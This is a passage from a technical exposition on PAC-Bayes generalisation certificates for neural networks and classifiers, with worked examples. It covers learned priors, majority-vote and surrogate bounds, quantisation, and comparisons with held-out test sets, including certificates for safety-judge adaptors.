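The certificate is the largest R(Q) that satisfies this inequality, so the last step is again binary KL inversion. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the first version in 2001. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* introduced the 2√n, which halved the logarithmic dependence on n.

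Suppose the company trains a randomised filter on 30,000 texts. Its average training error is 2%, its KL divergence from the prior is 500, and δ is 0.05. Then 2√n/δ is 6,928, and its logarithm is 8.8. The numerator is 508.8, and dividing by 30,000 gives K = 0.01696. The certificate is about 5.7%. To check this, we can put 0.0573 back into the formula:

0.02 ln(0.02/0.0573) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.9427) = −0.0211 + 0.0380 ≈ 0.0170.

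Many papers use a simpler square-root form, R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(K/2), which follows from the inequality used earlier to derive Hoeffding's bound from the Chernoff bound. In the example it gives 2% + 9.2% = 11.2%, almost twice the exact value.

Almost all of the penalty comes from the divergence. The certificate would be 2.4% if the posterior equalled the prior, and about 21% if the divergence were 5,000.

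### Why the bound holds

Let F(h) = n · kl(r(h), R(h)), which is large when a model's training error is far from its true risk. For one fixed model, the average of exp(F(h)) over possible datasets is at most 2√n. The proof for compression sets used the same fact. Maurer also proves that this average is at least √n for right-or-wrong losses, so tightening the bound could lower the numerator by at most ln 2, or about 0.7.

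Next, let Z be the average of exp(F(h)) over models h drawn from the prior P. Z depends on the dataset, but P was fixed beforehand, so the average of Z over possible datasets is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, Z is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The third step, called change of measure, moves from the prior to the posterior. For every Q,

the average of F(h) for h drawn from Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z.

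Alquier proves this in one line. Multiplying each P(h) by exp(F(h)) and dividing by the normalising constant Z gives a new distribution. The divergence of Q from this distribution is KL(Q‖P) + ln Z minus the average of F(h) under Q. A divergence can't be negative, so that average is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln Z.

Finally, the binary KL divergence is convex, so n · kl(r(Q), R(Q)) is at most the average of F(h) under Q. Combining this with the bounds on F and Z and dividing by n gives the theorem.

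Only one step of this argument depends on chance, the use of Markov's inequality to bound Z, which depends on the prior and the data but not on Q. If the dataset gives a small enough Z, the remaining steps are arithmetic and hold for all of the infinitely many posteriors at once. The company can therefore try a thousand posteriors, or search for the one with the lowest certificate, without dividing δ among them.

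Training errors need no special treatment either, because no step assumes that any model has zero training error. F(h) measures the gap between training error and true risk at any level of error. The non-consistent case is normal with PAC-Bayes, because a network that labels every training example correctly will usually get some wrong after random noise has shifted its weights.

### Finding a posterior for a neural network

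Some simpler versions of the bound have a formula for the best posterior. In one version Alquier analyses, the formula multiplies each model's prior weight by exp(−λr(h)), where λ is a number fixed in advance. But drawing a neural network from this distribution is too difficult in practice, so researchers restrict the search to Gaussian distributions in which each network weight varies independently around its own mean.

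If the prior for a weight has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the posterior has m and s, this weight adds

½ [ (m − m₀)²/s₀² + s²/s₀² − 1 + ln(s₀²/s²) ]

to the KL divergence. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation costs 0.5, and halving the standard deviation costs 0.32. These amounts add up quickly. If a network has a million weights and a total divergence of 500, each weight can move by only about 3% of its prior standard deviation, even if its spread doesn't change. A wider prior makes the same movement cheaper, but a posterior of similar width adds more noise to the weights, which raises the training error.

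A good certificate therefore requires a region of weights that is both wide and accurate. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, hypothesised that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds good solutions only where many nearby solutions are almost as good. They searched for such regions by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound.

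The search changes the weights' means and standard deviations in small steps that lower the bound, which requires a formula with a useful slope. The error count has none, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every predicted label the same. Training therefore replaces it with a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, cap the cross-entropy and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, as in the review experiment. They also replace binary KL inversion with an explicit formula. The one with the best overall results was the quadratic form

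(√(r + K/2) + √(K/2))²,

where r is the rescaled cross-entropy during training. At each step, the algorithm draws a random number V for each weight and sets the weight to m + sV. It then computes the slope by ordinary backpropagation and adjusts m and s. This method is called PAC-Bayes with Backprop.

None of these approximations affects the certificate's validity, because the theorem covers every posterior, however the search found it. The certificate is computed after training, using the actual error count and the exact inversion.

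The prior, however, must be fixed in advance, so trying several values for its settings, such as its standard deviation, and keeping the best requires the union bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that this raises the certificate very little. For 42 million combinations of settings, far more than they tried, the numerator rises by 17.6, which would raise the certificate in the worked example from 5.7% to 5.8%.

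### Estimating the training error

The training error r(Q) is an average over infinitely many networks, so the company can only estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing m networks from the posterior and averaging their training errors. A second binary KL inversion, with ln(2/δ′)/m as the right-hand side, then gives an upper limit on r(Q) that is too low with probability at most δ′. This limit replaces r(Q) in the PAC-Bayes bound, and the final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

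Dziugaite and Roy use 150,000 networks with δ = 0.025 and δ′ = 0.01, for a total confidence of 96.5%, as do Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. With the same number of networks and the same δ′, the observed average of 2% in the worked example would give a limit of 2.12%, and the certificate would rise from 5.7% to 5.9%. With only 1,000 networks, the certificate would be 8.4%. The company can reduce this part of the margin by using more networks, without labelling more texts, but running 150,000 networks on 30,000 texts takes 4.5 billion predictions.

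### The first certificates for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy tested their method on MNIST by separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They trained six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images until the networks made almost no training errors. They centred the prior on the random initial weights, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the images. The trained weights are also closer to the initial weights than to zero. They chose the prior's variance from a fixed list and accounted for the choice with a union bound. They then minimised the PAC-Bayes bound for 200,000 further steps.

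The resulting certificates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. To the authors' knowledge, they were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than training examples. The randomised networks had test errors of 3.2% to 3.5%, compared with 1.3% to 1.8% for the original networks, and training errors of just under 3%, compared with almost zero. For the network with the lowest certificate, the KL divergence was 5,144. With that divergence and a training error of 2.8%, their version of the theorem gives the published 16.1%, while the square-root form would have given about 24%.

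They also trained a network on random labels, which it could only memorise. The ordinary network reached a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 51%. After randomisation, its KL divergence was 201,131, about forty times the value with the true labels, and the bound was vacuous. Memorisation was therefore visible in the KL penalty but not in the training error.

Two years later, *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019) reported a much lower certificate of about 2.3% for all ten digits, with a test error of about 1.4%. It also used a prior centred on random weights. This result is hard to reconcile with the group's next paper, where a similar network with such a prior had a certificate of 31.6%. The group's early experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave certificates three times as high as the test errors.

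### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior centred on random weights is a poor guess because random weights classify correctly only by luck. To get a better prior, the company splits the data. It trains a network on the first part, centres the prior on the trained weights, and computes the certificate on the second part. The prior doesn't depend on the second part, so it counts as fixed in advance. Alquier traces the idea to Seeger's early work on PAC-Bayes.

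The formula stays the same, except that n and the training error now refer only to the second part (*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, 2021). The posterior may still depend on all the data, because the theorem allows any posterior. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues call a method self-certified if it uses all the available data to train a classifier and provides a tight certificate for it. They count a certificate as tight if it has the same order of magnitude as the best published test error for the dataset.

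Using more data for the prior usually lowers the KL divergence but leaves fewer points for computing the certificate. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) gives an example with 100 training points where using some of them for the prior clearly helps. Averaged over datasets, a linear version of the bound is vacuous for every prior that ignores the data, but it falls to about 0.15 when the first 24 points help to choose the prior.

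The prior can also be learned from all the data. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves that the bound still holds, with an extra penalty, if the method that chooses the prior is differentially private. This means that replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^η, for a small number η. The penalty grows with η. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the private training method used in the experiments was known to be private only in the limit of infinitely many steps. The lowest certificate on MNIST was 21%, for a classifier with a test error of 12%. Splitting the data gave much better results with the same type of network.

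The next table shows results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for networks trained with the quadratic formula. On MNIST, the learned priors used half of the 60,000 training images.

| Dataset and network | Prior | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Random weights | 9.2% | 31.6% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Learned on 50% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Random weights | 5.1% | 21.7% |
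| MNIST, convolutional | Learned on 50% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 50% | 16.7% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Learned on 70% | 14.6% | 18.1% |

With a random prior, the KL divergence affects the classifier as well as its certificate. Training keeps the divergence low by holding the weights close to the random ones, so the fully connected network has a test error of 9.2%, compared with 1.5% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

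The certificates with learned priors appear to be slightly too low. The lowest one for CIFAR-10, from another training formula, is 16.7%, with a training error of 15.5% and 15,000 images left for the certificate. The theorem gives 16.8% for these values even if the KL divergence is zero. The published figures fit the theorem if n is the size of the whole training set, including the images used to learn the prior. Counting only the images left for the certificate would raise the 18.1% in the table to between 18.2% and 20.6%, and the 2.8% to between 2.9% and 3.2%, depending on whether the reported divergences were also divided by the size of the whole training set. The certificates would still be far lower than those with random priors.

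### Is a learned prior just a train/test split?

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, exclude learned priors from their study. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach amounts to an ordinary train/test split with PAC-Bayes added, because the first part of the data trains the network and the second only tests it. On these tasks, the posteriors from earlier work barely differ from the priors and, according to the paper, perform no better.

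The published results mostly support this objection. With 70% of CIFAR-10 used for the prior, the network at the prior's centre has a test error of 14.9%, and the randomised posterior has 14.6%. On MNIST, the fully connected network's test error is 2.0% both before and after the search for a posterior.

An ordinary test would also have given a better certificate. Suppose the network at the prior's centre had been frozen after training on the first 35,000 photographs and had misclassified 14.9% of the other 15,000. Binomial tail inversion would then certify a risk of about 15.4% at the same total confidence, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificate for the randomised network is at least 18%.

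The posterior sometimes improves on the prior. For a nine-layer network with half of CIFAR-10 used for the prior, one training formula reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. But this required moving the posterior further from the prior, and its certificate was 37.3%. A formula that kept the posterior closer to the prior gave a test error of 24.5% and a certificate of 30.3%. On these datasets, the posterior could improve noticeably only if its certificate got worse. Small datasets need a separate comparison, because holding out examples does more harm there.

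### Tighter formulas in 2025

García-Pérez and colleagues went back to priors that use no data and derived two new explicit formulas. With r for the training error and K as before, they are

r + K + √(2rK)

and a version of the quadratic formula in which (1 − r)K replaces K. They prove that the first is always at least as tight as the quadratic formula and as an older one by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin, r + 2K + √(2rK). The second always improves on the quadratic formula too. The square-root form remains the tightest of these formulas over a large range of values, mostly when r or K is large. The table applies all of them to the worked example.

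| Formula | Certificate |
|---|---|
| Exact binary KL inversion | 5.7% |
| r + K + √(2rK) | 6.3% |
| Quadratic formula with (1 − r)K | 6.7% |
| Quadratic formula | 6.8% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 8.0% |
| Square-root form | 11.2% |

The final certificate doesn't need these formulas, since a computer can find the exact value instantly. They are mainly used in training, where they determine how much the KL divergence can increase in exchange for removing an error. In the worked example, removing one training error offsets about 1.1 units of extra divergence under the exact bound, but only 0.7 under the quadratic formula and 0.4 under the square-root form. Training with either formula therefore keeps the posterior too close to the prior.

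García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to avoid the formulas. Binary KL inversion has no simple expression, but its slope does, and training requires only the slope. Pascal Germain and colleagues used a special case of this method in 2009, but later researchers seem to have overlooked it.

The smooth loss is a second source of distortion. In these experiments the rescaled cross-entropy is several times smaller than the error rate, so training gives errors too little weight. The researchers found that the two are roughly proportional, so they multiplied the cross-entropy by a running estimate of the ratio. A third option is to adjust the weight of the KL term by trial and error. The following table gives the certificates for the error rate of a fully connected network on MNIST, with δ = 0.025.

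| Bound used in training | Plain cross-entropy | With ratio correction | With ratio correction and tuned KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic formula | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| r + K + √(2rK) | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Exact bound | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

With plain cross-entropy, the new formula clearly does better than the quadratic one. It even beats the exact bound, because its bias happens to offset some of the distortion from the smooth loss. Once the KL weight is tuned, the three are equal. The final 31.5% is almost the same as the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported five years earlier for a network of the same design. The new methods therefore make a good posterior easier to find, but on MNIST they don't lower the best certificate for this type of network and prior.

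García-Pérez and colleagues trained three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with between 9,946 and 315,722 weights. With the exact bound and the ratio correction, the certificates were 73.8% to 75.8%, compared with a 90% error rate for random guessing among ten classes. For the five-layer network, both explicit formulas gave certificates above 90%, while the exact bound gave 75.6%. They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. That is true only for priors that use no data, since learned priors had already given certificates of around 20% in 2020.

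The certified networks are also poor classifiers, with training errors of up to about 60%. For the larger networks the researchers tried, the KL divergence ended at zero, which means training had left the posterior at its random starting point, and the certificate was vacuous. They attribute these weak results to a penalty that grows with the total number of weights, even though a trained network may effectively use far fewer dimensions.

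## How does a certificate pass to the one model that is deployed?

A company usually releases a single ordinary network, trained on all its data at full precision. The training-data certificates described so far cover other models: a randomised classifier, a rounded and compressed model, or a network trained on a few selected examples. The difference can matter to users. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must not get a different answer each time the classifier runs.

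### Why the posterior can't shrink to one network

If the prior is continuous, such as a Gaussian, choosing a posterior that puts all its weight on the released network makes the KL divergence infinite, because the prior gives every individual network a probability of zero.

Under the Gaussian formula, the divergence grows without limit as the posterior narrows. If the posterior's standard deviation is a thousandth of the prior's, each network weight adds about 6.4, even if its mean hasn't moved. A million weights add about 6.4 million, which is far too much for 30,000 texts. Each further halving of the standard deviation adds about 0.69 per weight. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a discrete prior over all storable networks would give a finite penalty, but at 16 bits per weight it would be about 11 million.

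Another approach, which works for some losses, is to certify the randomised classifier and release the network at the posterior's centre. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) does this for controllers of linear systems, whose cost is a convex quadratic function of the averaged parameters. The cost at the average parameters is therefore at most the average cost, so the certificate also holds for the central controller. The zero-one loss lacks this property. Suppose a filter has a single weight w and flags harmful texts only if w² is greater than 1. The filters with w = 2 and w = −2 both work, but their average, w = 0, flags nothing.

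"Disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds cover one network drawn at random from the posterior and then kept. The company can release that network, but it has to accept whichever one it draws.

### Letting the models vote

The company can take a vote of all the models in the posterior, weighting each by its posterior probability, instead of drawing one model for each text. The vote always gives the same answer to the same text.

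For a given text, let W be the share of the voting weight on models that get it wrong. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least one half, which means that 2W is at least 1. The vote's zero-one loss is therefore at most 2W on every text. The average of W over all texts is R(Q), the risk of the randomised classifier, so

risk of the vote ≤ 2R(Q).

A certificate of 5.7% for the randomised filter doubles to 11.4% for the vote. The bound is exact if models holding half the weight err on some texts and no model errs on the others, with ties counted as errors. If all the models err on the same texts, the vote's risk is R(Q), and if their errors are independent, it can be much lower.

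The factor of two is a particular problem when the voters are weak, as Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015) point out in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*. Suppose 101 equally weighted filters each have a risk of 40% and make independent errors. Their vote is wrong on only about 2% of texts, but the bound is 80%.

Tighter bounds account for how often the voters err together. For example, the vote's loss is also at most 4W², and the average of W² is the probability that two models drawn independently from the posterior both get the same text wrong. Four times this probability is a second-order bound, which is lower than 2R(Q) if the second model errs less than half the time when the first does. For the 101 filters, it gives 65%.

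Germain and colleagues analyse the C-bound, which combines the voters' average quality with their average disagreement. For two classes it is

risk of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2r)² / (1 − 2d),

where r is R(Q), which must be below one half, and d is the probability that two models drawn from the posterior disagree. For the 101 filters, r is 0.40 and d is about 0.475, so the bound is 19%. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, and Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues (2006), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*, note that a large unlabelled sample can improve their bounds.

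These figures assume that the company knows r, d and the joint error rate. In practice it must bound them from data, which can cancel the advantage. The second-order bound multiplies any estimation margin by four instead of two, and its KL divergence counts twice because the bound involves two models. Leblanc and Germain compared the bounds on twelve datasets, training a separate vote with each bound. The second-order certificate was higher than the factor-of-two certificate on all twelve, and the C-bound was higher on all seven datasets where they could use it.

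The votes trained with the second-order bound were usually more accurate, though. On MNIST, their test error was 4.4% instead of 8.0%, but their certificate was 44.7% instead of 26.9%. The tighter formulas therefore help most when the voters are weak and make different errors, and there are enough data to measure this precisely. They can also be useful for training even when the certificate is worse.

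### Extracting a guarantee for one model

Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation between the risk of a single model h and the risk of the randomised classifier. Let a be the randomised classifier's error rate on texts that h gets right, and b its error rate on texts that h gets wrong. Then

R(Q) = b · R(h) + a · (1 − R(h)), so R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a).

If R(Q) is 5.7%, a is 2% and b is 80%, the risk of h is 4.7%, lower than that of the randomised classifier. For a majority vote, a is at least 0 and b is at least one half, and setting both to these minimums gives the worst case, which is the factor-of-two bound.

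A better certificate needs higher guaranteed values for a and b. One version of the method estimates them from the training data with PAC-Bayes bounds, but it is valid only if h was fixed before anyone saw the data. In that case the company could instead count h's errors on the same data and use binomial tail inversion. The estimate of b also uses only the texts that h gets wrong. With 600 such texts and a KL divergence of 500, an observed b of 0.8 guarantees only about 0.2, less than the one half that a vote already guarantees.

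The more useful version covers weighted votes chosen after seeing the data, and it relies on limits for a and b that hold with certainty. If three voters have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the vote can be wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, and any two have at least 60% of the weight. So b is at least 0.6, and the vote's risk is at most 1.67 times R(Q) instead of twice. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the factor falls to 1.11.

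With many voters, finding the smallest possible losing majority requires splitting the weights into two groups whose totals are as equal as possible. This is the partition problem, which is hard in general, but Leblanc and Germain solve it with an existing integer-programming tool. After training, they adjust the weights to make an even split impossible, for example by setting small weights to zero and increasing large ones.

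Their voters were simple threshold rules fixed in advance for the two-class datasets, and 200 decision trees for those with more classes. They trained half the trees on each half of the data and certified each group of trees on the half it wasn't trained on. The table compares their method with the factor-of-two bound on six of the twelve datasets.

| Dataset | Factor-of-two certificate | Test error | New certificate | Test error |
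|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 46.9% | 22.2% | 23.2% | 21.7% |
| Mushrooms | 12.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Cod-RNA | 40.2% | 12.0% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40.7% | 17.1% | 26.6% | 25.4% |
| MNIST | 26.9% | 8.0% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Sensor | 16.8% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The new method had the lowest certificate on all twelve datasets, but some of its votes were much less accurate. On MNIST, the certificate fell by three percentage points while the test error almost tripled. The small gap between the certificate and the test error suggests that one tree has nearly all the weight. On the mushroom data, the certificate was exactly half the old one at the same test error, which would be expected if a single threshold rule dominated both votes. The weighted union bound could certify such a rule directly.

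The Sensor result is more impressive. It uses a Dirichlet posterior. Each draw from this posterior is a complete set of voting weights instead of a single voter, so it is already a vote. On MNIST, this posterior gave a much more accurate vote, with 4.3% test error, but its certificate was 31.3%.

With more than two classes, the certificate remains valid but can be too pessimistic, because the method counts a vote as wrong whenever at least half of the weight is on wrong labels. If 40% of the weight is on the correct digit and no other digit has more than 20%, the correct digit wins, but the vote still counts as an error. For Gaussian distributions over the voting weights, Leblanc and Germain derived a formula for the randomised risk with any number of classes, but they found useful limits on a and b only for two classes. They leave the extension from votes to neural networks to future work.

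### Certifying a network through a surrogate

A surrogate lets the company certify an ordinary network without changing it. The company releases its preferred network, the target f, and trains a second model h that is easier to certify. If f gets a text wrong, either h gets it wrong too, or h gets it right and the two models disagree. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f(x) ≠ h(x)).

The company can bound R(h) with any valid certificate. To bound the disagreement rate, it runs both models on fresh unlabelled texts, counts how often their answers differ and applies binomial tail inversion. Suppose the surrogate has a certificate of 5% and the models disagree on 100 of 10,000 texts. At δ = 0.05, the disagreement rate is at most 1.2%, so the target's certificate is 6.2%. If the surrogate's certificate also uses δ = 0.05, the target's certificate holds with at least 90% confidence.

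The target can have any architecture and any training method, and the formula doesn't depend on its size. The unlabelled texts must come from the data distribution and must not have influenced either model. If the company uses them to choose or train the surrogate, it needs another union bound.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet and colleagues tested this on two targets. One was a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and the other was a ResNet18 (a standard 18-layer image network) on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%. They set aside a tenth of the training images for validation and a fifth of the rest (10,800 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10) to measure disagreement. The table gives the targets' certificates with δ = 0.01, averaged over five runs.

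| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random coreset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Trained on the best non-random coreset | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Model compression (description length) | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |

Two earlier kinds of bound, computed for comparison, apply directly to an unmodified network. A bound based on dividing the inputs into regions gave 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, the second of which is slightly worse than random guessing. A bound based on the size of the network's weights exceeded 100 million percent on both.

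The random coreset gives the lowest certificates, but its surrogate is in effect certified by a held-out test. Some other surrogates are certified in nearly the same way. The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 was pretrained on 60% or 70% of the training images, and its final KL divergence was only 1.6, so the posterior had barely moved from the prior. For model compression, the researchers pretrained on half of the images and found that the certified stage improved the network little, if at all.

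The CIFAR-10 certificates are far above the target's error because the method counts many of the surrogate's mistakes twice. The compressed surrogate has a test error of 14.95% and a certificate of 20.15%. The target is much more accurate, so many of their disagreements are on images that the target gets right and the surrogate gets wrong. The disagreement bound still adds another 14.9 percentage points.

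More data can't remove this effect. The surrogate h and the target f disagree at a rate of at least R(h) − R(f), so the bound is at least 2R(h) − R(f). Using the measured test errors, this minimum is 24% for the compressed surrogate and 17% for the PAC-Bayes one. A good surrogate must therefore be nearly as accurate as the target. This was the case on MNIST, where the compressed surrogate's test error was 0.89% and disagreement added only one percentage point to the bound.

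The number of unlabelled examples matters less. On MNIST, the disagreement bound varied a lot between runs with fewer than 1,000 images and improved little beyond that. Bazinet and colleagues suggest using 1,000 to 2,000. If those examples have labels, the company can test the target directly. For the ResNet18, a direct test on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images would give a certificate of about 6.5% at the model's measured error rate.

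### Training the surrogate to agree

The company can try to reduce disagreement by training the surrogate to imitate the target. Bazinet and colleagues did this on the Amazon reviews for DistilBERT and for GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. The target labelled a large set of unlabelled reviews, and a small adaptor learned from both these labels and the real ones. Because the surrogate now depends on the unlabelled reviews, its description length enters the disagreement bound as well as its own certificate.

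They certified the Huber loss, which measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. In their version it ranges from 0 to 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a certificate of 0.152. The paper calls both certificates non-vacuous because they are below the maximum loss. However, a model that gives every review a 50% chance of being positive has a Huber loss of 0.08. Only DistilBERT's certificate is below that, so GPT-2's is vacuous by this stricter test.

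The Huber loss works with unlabelled data because it can't change much when the predicted probabilities change only a little. Cross-entropy can change sharply when a probability is close to zero, so its bound from unlabelled data is usually vacuous. The researchers instead compare the two models' cross-entropy on a labelled held-out set. This gives up the method's main advantage, since the same set could be used to test the target model directly.

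### Certifying the loss from quantisation

The disagreement bound is also useful when a company changes a model after certifying it. Developers often quantise a network before release to make it faster and save memory. A certificate for the original doesn't cover the quantised version, but the difference between their risks is at most their disagreement rate. This holds even if both networks are far too large for a useful training-data certificate.

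Bazinet and colleagues measured this for the same two language models. With four bits per weight, they obtained disagreement bounds of about 2% for both, although GPT-2 needed extra training that accounted for the rounding. Eight bits gave the lowest bounds, while rounding every weight to two bits greatly reduced performance.

Suppose the company has certified its original filter at 2.9% with a held-out test. If the disagreement bound for the quantised version is 2%, the company can certify that version at 4.9% without labelling more texts. The quantised filter may be just as accurate as the original, because some changed answers may correct old mistakes. If the company compares several quantised versions on the same unlabelled texts and picks one, it must divide δ among them.

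### Choosing a route

The vote bounds need no unlabelled data, but they apply only if the company releases the vote and runs every voter with a positive weight on each text. This is practical for 200 small decision trees, but the exact vote for a Gaussian posterior over a neural network's weights involves infinitely many networks. A vote among a hundred sampled networks is a different classifier and needs its own guarantee. Leblanc and Germain's method can lower the certificate of a vote, but the company should check whether the adjusted weights make the vote less accurate.

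Of these routes, only a surrogate covers an ordinary network without changing it. It requires a second model and fresh unlabelled data, and the target's certificate is always higher than the surrogate's. On CIFAR-10, the company could release the PAC-Bayes surrogate, with a certificate of 14.0% and a test error of 11.3%, or the ResNet18, with a certificate of 28.1% and a test error of 5.8%. The ResNet18 is probably the better classifier, but the company would reject it if it always chose the model with the lower certificate.

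## When does a training-data certificate beat a held-out test?

A held-out test uses up labelled examples that could have trained the model. A training-data certificate leaves every example available for training but adds a penalty for complexity. Which gives the lower number depends on the size of the penalty and on how much worse the model gets when trained on less data.

### What a certificate is worth in test examples

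Most of the training-data certificates so far end with binary KL inversion and a right-hand side of C/n. Here C is the whole penalty, including the confidence term, and n is the number of examples that the bound counts. A held-out test on m examples has ln(1/δ)/m in the same place. If the model's error rate is the same on both sets, the two certificates are equal when

m = n · ln(1/δ) / C.

The table applies this formula to four earlier examples.

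| Certificate | Examples counted | Penalty C | Equivalent held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-bit safety adaptor (δ = 0.05) | 792 | 69.8 | 34 examples |
| Digits 0 and 8, 66 images chosen (δ = 0.01) | 10,531 | 416.8 | 116 examples |
| Randomised filter, KL divergence of 500 (δ = 0.05) | 30,000 | 508.8 | 177 examples |
| Review classifier, 1,138 reviews chosen (δ = 0.01) | 142,862 | about 6,660 | 99 examples |

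The review classifier's certificate uses almost 143,000 reviews, but a test on 99 held-out reviews would have given about the same risk bound. A certificate of this kind can therefore be better than a held-out test only if the company can't spare a hundred or so labelled examples, or if leaving them out of training makes the model clearly worse.

Stable compression certificates use a different formula and are much more competitive with held-out tests. For the review classifier, the stable certificate would be between 5.7% and 6.2%. Testing the same classifier on a tenth of the 144,000 reviews would give a certificate of about 6.1%. But the network trained without Pick-To-Learn was more accurate, and the same test would certify it at about 4.6%.

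### Thirty examples in total

With very little data, even a small test set takes examples that training needs. Foong and colleagues asked how tight PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds could be with roughly 30 to 60 examples. They used artificial tasks in which each input was a single number, and the label depended on whether a random smooth curve was above or below a threshold at that point. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to choose the prior and posterior that minimized the average PAC-Bayes bound, and trained others to do well on held-out points. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks with δ = 0.1. Nobody could do this for an ordinary dataset, but it shows how tight the bounds can be in principle.

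The best PAC-Bayes certificates, which used 40% of the points to learn the prior, were slightly lower than any held-out certificate from binary KL inversion. Held-out certificates from binomial tail inversion were lower still, and the best of them came from training on 40% of the points and testing on the other 60%. With 30 points, that means training on 12 and testing on 18.

The method of proof is part of the explanation. Foong and colleagues show that a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds can't on average do better than the usual formula without its ln(2√n) term. If the posterior equals the prior, this shortened formula is binary KL inversion, which is looser than the exact calculation, binomial tail inversion. With one error in 18 examples, binary KL inversion gives 24.4% and binomial tail inversion gives 19.9%. Foong and colleagues left open whether some PAC-Bayes bound could match the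 exact calculation in this case.

However, the classifier with the lowest certificate, trained on 40% of the points in the 40/60 split, had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes classifier. A team that cares more about accuracy than about the guarantee would do better with the PAC-Bayes classifier here.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their study of self-certified networks. They took four public datasets with between 3,751 and 11,183 examples and deleted up to 98% of each. When they deleted at least 75%, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly lower than both kinds of held-out certificate. The held-out certificates reached 70% to 80% on the email dataset Spambase and on Bioresponse, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% on Spambase and below 50% on Bioresponse. The researchers suggest that the disagreement comes from their use of real data and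 a different training method.

I think the size of the test set matters more. The held-out test used only 10% of the data, which is nine emails when Spambase is cut to 92. At the confidence level used, even a perfect score on nine emails certifies only that the error rate is at most 31%. The reported results are similar with 20% held out, but that is still only 18 emails, and the best share to hold out in the artificial tasks was 60%.

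The PAC-Bayes figure for Spambase also looks too low if it refers to the smallest version. At least half of the emails were used to train the prior, leaving at most 46 for the certificate. Even with a KL divergence of zero, a certificate below 20% would require an error rate under 3% on those 46, which would be surprisingly good for a network trained on so few emails. In the group's earlier certificates, n appeared to include the prior's training data, and the same may be true here.

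### Safety judges with and without a test set

Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples in their four safety benchmarks, computed the held-out bound by binary KL inversion, and subtracted from it the certificate computed on the full training set.

The training-data certificate was lower than the held-out bound when the held-out share was small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became lower at a share of about 10% on these two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three points of each other.

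These results roughly match the formula for m, which puts the crossover at 4% for an 80-bit adaptor on Egida and at 0.8% for a 528-bit adaptor on Aegis. The later crossover on Egida could be due to the loss of training data or a higher error rate on held-out examples.

On Egida, binomial tail inversion would further reduce the share of data that must be held out for a test to beat the training-data certificates. If a judge gets 8 of 40 held-out examples wrong, binary KL inversion gives an upper bound of 38% on its error rate, about the same as the published certificates of 36% to 40%. Binomial tail inversion, which is exact, gives 33%, so holding out 5% of the data would probably have been enough.

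A held-out test also lets the team use a better judge. Ordinary LoRA adaptors had vacuous training-data certificates, but a held-out test doesn't depend on the adaptors' length. The next table applies the highest LoRA test error on each benchmark to a small held-out set and compares the result with the lowest LoRA-GT certificate.

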